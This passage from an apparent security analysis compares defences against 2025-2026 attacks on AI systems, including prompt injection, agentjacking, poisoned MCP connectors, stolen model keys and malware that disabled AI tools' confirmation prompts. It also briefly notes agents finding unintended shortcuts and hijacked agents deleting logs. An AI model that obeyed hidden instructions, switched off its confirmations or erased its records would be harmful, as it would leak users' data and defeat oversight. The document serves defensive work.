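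News coverage has done little to test the figures. IT Brew (2026) and CyberScoop both repeated the 89% without asking how CrowdStrike arrived at it. The company is worth asking, because it may already have much of the data needed for a better answer. In the Nx case, it knows which customers' machines ran the malicious code, and its sensors may have recorded whether an AI tool started afterwards. If CrowdStrike reported the number of such cases each year, along with its number of customers, readers could judge how quickly attacks on AI are growing.

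## Which defences would have stopped these attacks

The Global Threat Report has two pages of recommendations, including one paragraph on protecting AI systems. CrowdStrike recommends six measures in that paragraph and, judging by the product descriptions at the end of the report, sells something related to each of them.

| Recommendation | Related product or service |
|---|---|
| Monitor employees' use of AI tools | Falcon AI Detection and Response (AIDR) |
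| Control access | AIDR, Next-Gen Identity Security |
| Use data classification rules to prevent leaks | Falcon Data Protection |
| Protect in-house AI from prompt injection and other attacks while it runs | AIDR, AI Red Team Services |
| Assess the security of outside suppliers | SaaS Security Assessment, which covers third-party integrations |
| Require secure settings and vulnerability checks for new AI products and their dependencies | Falcon Exposure Management, AI Systems Security Assessment |

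Data classification means labelling files by how sensitive they are, so that software can, for example, stop an employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot. It mainly prevents leaks by a company's own staff, and none of CrowdStrike's five cases from 2025 involved such a leak.

The six measures are sensible but vague. CrowdStrike doesn't say how quickly a company should patch an AI server, or which actions an agent should never take alone. Some of its most relevant advice is under other headings, where it tells companies to check software dependencies, require signed code and give service accounts only the permissions they need.

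Protection against prompt injection would have made little difference in 2025, because only one of the five cases, the phishing email, hid text in something an AI was reading. AIDR covers prompts on employees' computers, so it might have detected the Nx malware's request, but the Global Threat Report doesn't mention a case where it did.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C urges caution about filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

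### A list of AI tools and connectors

An inventory records which AI tools, connectors and keys a company uses, where they run and who is responsible for them. It doesn't block attacks, but it helps the company respond much faster. When Northflank told customers to replace every key they had stored there, a company with a good inventory could have started at once.

Inventories are hard to keep complete. Verizon's figure of 45% for employees' use of unapproved AI tools suggests that many companies' inventories would miss a lot of these tools, and some victims of the Nx attack hadn't chosen to install Nx.

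An allow list is stricter, because employees can use only the tools on it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, recommends an allow list of approved tools and versions. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

Approving connectors by version would have mattered with postmark-mcp. A reviewer who asked Postmark would have learned that the company had no connector on npm. A less careful reviewer might have tested one of the first 15 versions, found that it worked and approved it. If the approval covered only that version, the malicious 16th version would still have needed a new review.

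### Patching and keeping servers off the open internet

A fix for the 2025 Langflow flaw was available when the flaw became public, so a company that installed the fix promptly would have avoided most of the later attacks. In 2026, attackers began using another Langflow flaw about 20 hours after the advisory was published. Few companies can reliably find, test and install a fix that quickly.

A server is safer if outsiders can't reach it. Langflow is mainly a tool for staff, so a company can put it on a private network that employees log in to. Outsiders then can't send requests to a vulnerable function, even before a fix exists.

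A private network doesn't work for a server that customers have to use, such as Mittwald's, and it fails if an attacker steals an employee's login. Patching probably wouldn't have helped Mittwald either, because the company seems to have learned of the flaw from the attack.

CrowdStrike recommends checking "new AI products" for vulnerabilities, but a single check at installation isn't enough. A company that checked its Langflow server in January 2026 would have found nothing wrong with the function that attackers exploited in March.

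### Waiting before installing updates

Some package managers, the programs that download packages, can refuse any version younger than a chosen age. The delay gives security companies and other users time to find malicious code.

A one-day delay in installing updates would have kept out the main malicious Nx package, which npm removed after about four hours, and the poisoned Mastra packages, which Mastra dealt with in under six hours. The two versions of the Trivy extension came out on consecutive days and were gone by the end of the second day, so a two-day delay would have kept them out too. These delays would have had to apply to every program that downloads updates, including code editors and their extensions.

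Delaying updates is less useful against malicious code that nobody notices quickly. It also conflicts with fast patching, since a company that waits a week to install every update will be exposed to flaws like Langflow's. The company could make an exception for security fixes, but attackers could then describe a malicious release as a security fix.

Verifying a package's signature requires no delay, so it could have blocked the malicious Nx versions on the first day, though not packages from a group like UNC6780, which can publish through a project's real release process.

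The agencies advise companies to make sure that components come from trusted sources and are up to date. This guidance is less helpful on this point, because a company that took "up to date" to mean the newest version would have installed the poisoned Mastra packages.

### Narrower and shorter-lived credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend short-lived credentials that allow only the actions their user needs. They want companies to replace permanent keys with ones that expire when a job is finished, and to issue powerful credentials only when an agent needs them.

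The thefts of model keys show why a company needs keys that both expire quickly and have narrow permissions. In the October 2026 case that Wiz described, the attackers tested the stolen key within 30 minutes but waited four days before using it heavily. If it had expired after a day, they would have sent perhaps a hundred requests instead of about 800,000. In CrowdStrike's case from May, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, so a key that expired after an hour would not have prevented the attack. A key with narrower permissions would have been a better defence there because it couldn't have got past the access form.

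Short-lived credentials offer little protection if their permissions are too broad. In the Amazon cloud takeover that followed the Nx attack, the intruders used temporary credentials to give themselves full administrator rights.

Narrow permissions could also have limited the Salesloft theft. A website chat assistant may need to add new contacts to Salesforce, but it may not need to read every existing customer record.

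The agencies also advise giving each agent its own identity. If five agents share one key, the company can't tell from its records which one an attacker misused, and cancelling the key interrupts all five.

### Spending limits and alerts

A spending limit makes the supplier reject requests once an account has spent a set amount. At the illustrative prices used earlier for LLMjacking, the October attackers ran up between $540 and $6,600 an hour. A limit of $500 a day would have stopped them in less than an hour. The total bill without a limit was $16,200 to $198,000 at the same prices.

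An alert can't stop the spending until someone acts on it, so it helps in a 30-hour attack but not in a two-minute one. Unit 42 warned that a thief with a privileged account may be able to remove spending limits, so a different account should control them. A thief who uses up the day's allowance also cuts off the company's own software, so a low limit could cause an outage at the scheduling company, whose product depends on a model.

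CrowdStrike's February recommendations don't mention spending limits. This is a notable gap because, in the company's August follow-up, the most common way to disrupt an organisation's AI was to run up its costs.

### Confirmation by a person

If an AI tool needs a person's approval before it acts, that person has a chance to notice an attack. The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. They add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

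The malware in the Nx attack turned confirmations off, although Wiz found that Claude's setting for this sometimes needed its own approval. If administrators can block that setting on company laptops, malware running as an ordinary user will find it harder to turn confirmations off.

Confirmation is less reliable when the attacker's request looks normal. In Tenet's agentjacking demonstration, the malicious command looked like advice for fixing a real error. A programmer who had asked the agent to fix errors might well have approved it.

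People also get used to approving an agent's requests. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among its ten main risks for AI agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for Agentic AI* explains that people miss mistakes because they trust an agent's confident output too much.

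Asking less often can therefore make confirmation safer. Suppose the scheduling company's agent answers 400 emails a day and an employee spends 15 seconds approving each reply. That takes 100 minutes a day, and by the afternoon the employee will probably be approving replies without reading them. If the agent's software asks only when a reply would go to a new address or include several customers' records, the employee might get ten requests a day. A reply that followed the hidden instruction to send customers' bookings to a stranger would trigger both rules.

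### Keeping agents away from secrets

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, so an attacker who controls it gains less. The simplest form is to run a coding assistant in a separate environment that contains its current project but no passwords.

In the Nx attack, confining Gemini to one folder stopped almost a quarter of the attempts to use it, which is some field evidence that confinement helps. But the malware's ordinary code stole most of the secrets, so a company would have to isolate everything that installs packages.

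For agents that read outside material, David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. When the scheduling company's agent reads a customer's email, for example, it could look up only that customer's bookings. A hidden instruction to collect other customers' bookings would fail even if the model followed it.

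This rule works because ordinary software enforces it and the model cannot override it. David C thinks designers should rely on such safeguards more than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. But the software must still identify who wrote the text. If it trusts the sender's address on an email, an attacker who forges a customer's address can get that customer's bookings.

### Logging what agents do

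Logs help a company discover an attack and work out what the attacker took. David C suggests recording a model's inputs, outputs and tool use. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed attempts can give an early warning.

Several victims may have had such a warning. Mittwald's attacker first tested the flaw six days before exploiting it. In CrowdStrike's case from May, the service refused the attacker's first request to run a model, and the October attackers first asked for a model that the key didn't give access to. A rule that reported the first use of an unfamiliar model could have caught either theft before most of the spending.

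Someone still has to notice the warning, and the agencies admit that agents' logs are often large and repetitive, which makes important entries hard to find. They also warn that when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the records can look legitimate. For example, a company that kept only its agent's own records would have missed the extra address that postmark-mcp added to each email.

An attacker who controls an agent may also try to delete the evidence. The agencies therefore advise running agents where they can't change their logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

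### Incidents and controls compared

In the table, an asterisk marks an effect that investigators or the affected organisation recorded. The other entries are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Incident | Could have stopped it | Could have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Nx packages | Delayed or verified updates | Confining AI tools to one folder\*, confirmations that malware can't turn off\*, narrow credentials |
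| Langflow, 2025 | The fixed version\*, no access from the internet | Narrow credentials |
| LiteLLM gateway, Microsoft's case | Patching, no access from the internet | Narrow credentials, spending limits |
| Mittwald's MCP server | No listed control, on the public facts | Monitoring\*, short-lived tokens |
| postmark-mcp | Allow list with a check on the publisher | Email logs\* |
| Mastra packages | Delayed or verified updates | Isolated development machines |
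| Phishing email with hidden text | No listed control | A second mail filter that doesn't use a language model |
| Cloud key, May 2026 | A narrower key | The supplier's request limit\*, a spending limit |
| Platform customer's key, October 2026 | A key that expired within four days | Spending limit, alerts on unfamiliar models |
| Salesloft's Drift tokens | No listed control | Narrower tokens, monitoring of their use |

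Narrower or shorter-lived credentials appear in seven of the ten rows, more than any other control, although they mostly limit the damage rather than prevent the attack. They are an old defence, not specific to language models. The two controls designed for AI agents, human confirmation and restricting what an agent can reach, help less with these incidents because most of the attackers didn't have to fool a model. These two controls would matter much more if prompt injection became a common way to steal data.

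### How official guidance compares

CrowdStrike and the official bodies agree on basic defences such as controlling access, monitoring AI systems and checking outside components. They also agree that AI security is mostly an extension of ordinary security. The May guidance tells organisations to handle it within their existing security programmes. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft published in December 2025 by the American standards institute NIST, likewise adds AI to a framework that companies already use.

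The biggest difference is over how much work to give AI agents. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. CrowdStrike explains how to secure AI but never suggests using less of it. That advice would be awkward for a company that sells protection for AI agents, but CrowdStrike also had much less space, with two pages to cover every kind of attack, while the agencies wrote 28 on agents alone.

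CrowdStrike's AI advice also leaves out several specific controls in the joint guidance:

- human approval for high-impact actions
- credentials that expire when a job is finished
- isolation of agents from each other and from their logs
- a way to return a system to an earlier, safe state

CrowdStrike knows about some of the omitted defences, since one of its products grants access only when someone needs it. The omissions matter most to readers who treat the AI paragraph as a complete checklist.

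The NCSC went further in interim guidance in August 2026. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the guidance tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing any technical control. An agent might only make suggestions, act with a person's approval, or act alone. The guidance also calls for a kill switch and warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC also recommends sandboxing agents.

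NIST has not finished its more detailed advice on agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's standard list of security controls, and it plans separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The title says "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told American agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On 9 November NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December. NIST staff are also writing a series on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The second part is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

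OWASP (2025) released its list for agents in December 2025, before CrowdStrike's report. The two cover some of the same threats, including hidden instructions that change an agent's goal and supply-chain attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* also lists tool misuse and abuse of identities and privileges. The OWASP list applies well to postmark-mcp and the hijacking of email agents, but less well to LLMjacking, because an attacker who steals a model key can use the model without an agent.

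OWASP's most useful addition is the principle of least agency. Aikido, a security company, summarises it as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes beyond limiting permissions. For example, an agent might need permission to issue refunds but not the freedom to decide when to issue them.

Some new guidance addresses attackers' use of AI. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December 2026 CISA called for tighter access controls and advance authorization after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. Tighter access controls would help against both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, but these intrusions are not evidence that anyone attacked the victims' AI.

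### Evidence that the controls work

Neither CrowdStrike's recommendations nor the joint guidance gives a figure for how much any control reduces successful attacks. The agencies write that today's tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of the agents' security "nearly impossible".

The available measurements cover only a few of the controls. In tests of Opus 4.6 operating a screen, added safeguards cut the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The safeguards helped, but not enough for a company to rely on them alone.

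Basic controls are often missing. About 40% of the exposed MCP servers in the Fudan survey had no login. The survey doesn't measure how many companies keep their servers private.

Organisations can also be slow to cancel stolen credentials, as they were after the Nx attack. Expiry dates would have helped because credentials that expire stop working even if the victim doesn't notice the theft.

### What the controls cost

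Most of these controls make agents less useful. The Record, a security news site, reports that the rule that matches an agent's privileges to those of the person whose text it reads would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as the rule's author acknowledged. In agentjacking, for example, strangers can write the Sentry error reports that a coding agent reads, so under the rule the agent could no longer run commands as the programmer. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from fixing errors on its own, which is what the programmer wanted it for.

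A company can recover some of this usefulness by dividing the work. One agent could read the error report and suggest a change without being able to run anything. A programmer could then review the suggestion before a second agent applied it. This takes longer, and a harmful change could still get through if the programmer missed it.

Companies may be tempted to loosen the controls over time, because employees notice when a control delays them but rarely see the attacks it prevents. The agencies describe an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction" and checks its permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments.

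The agencies recommend starting with little access and adding more as a company learns how an agent behaves. They also suggest considering whether a task needs an agent. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice on low-risk tasks, after an incident that it linked to agents finding unintended shortcuts.

The scheduling company's email agent probably fails the low-risk test, because it can read customers' bookings. The company could keep the agent for general questions and send customers to a web page where they log in to see their own bookings. The page would answer fewer kinds of questions than the agent, but instructions hidden in an email would have no effect on the page.
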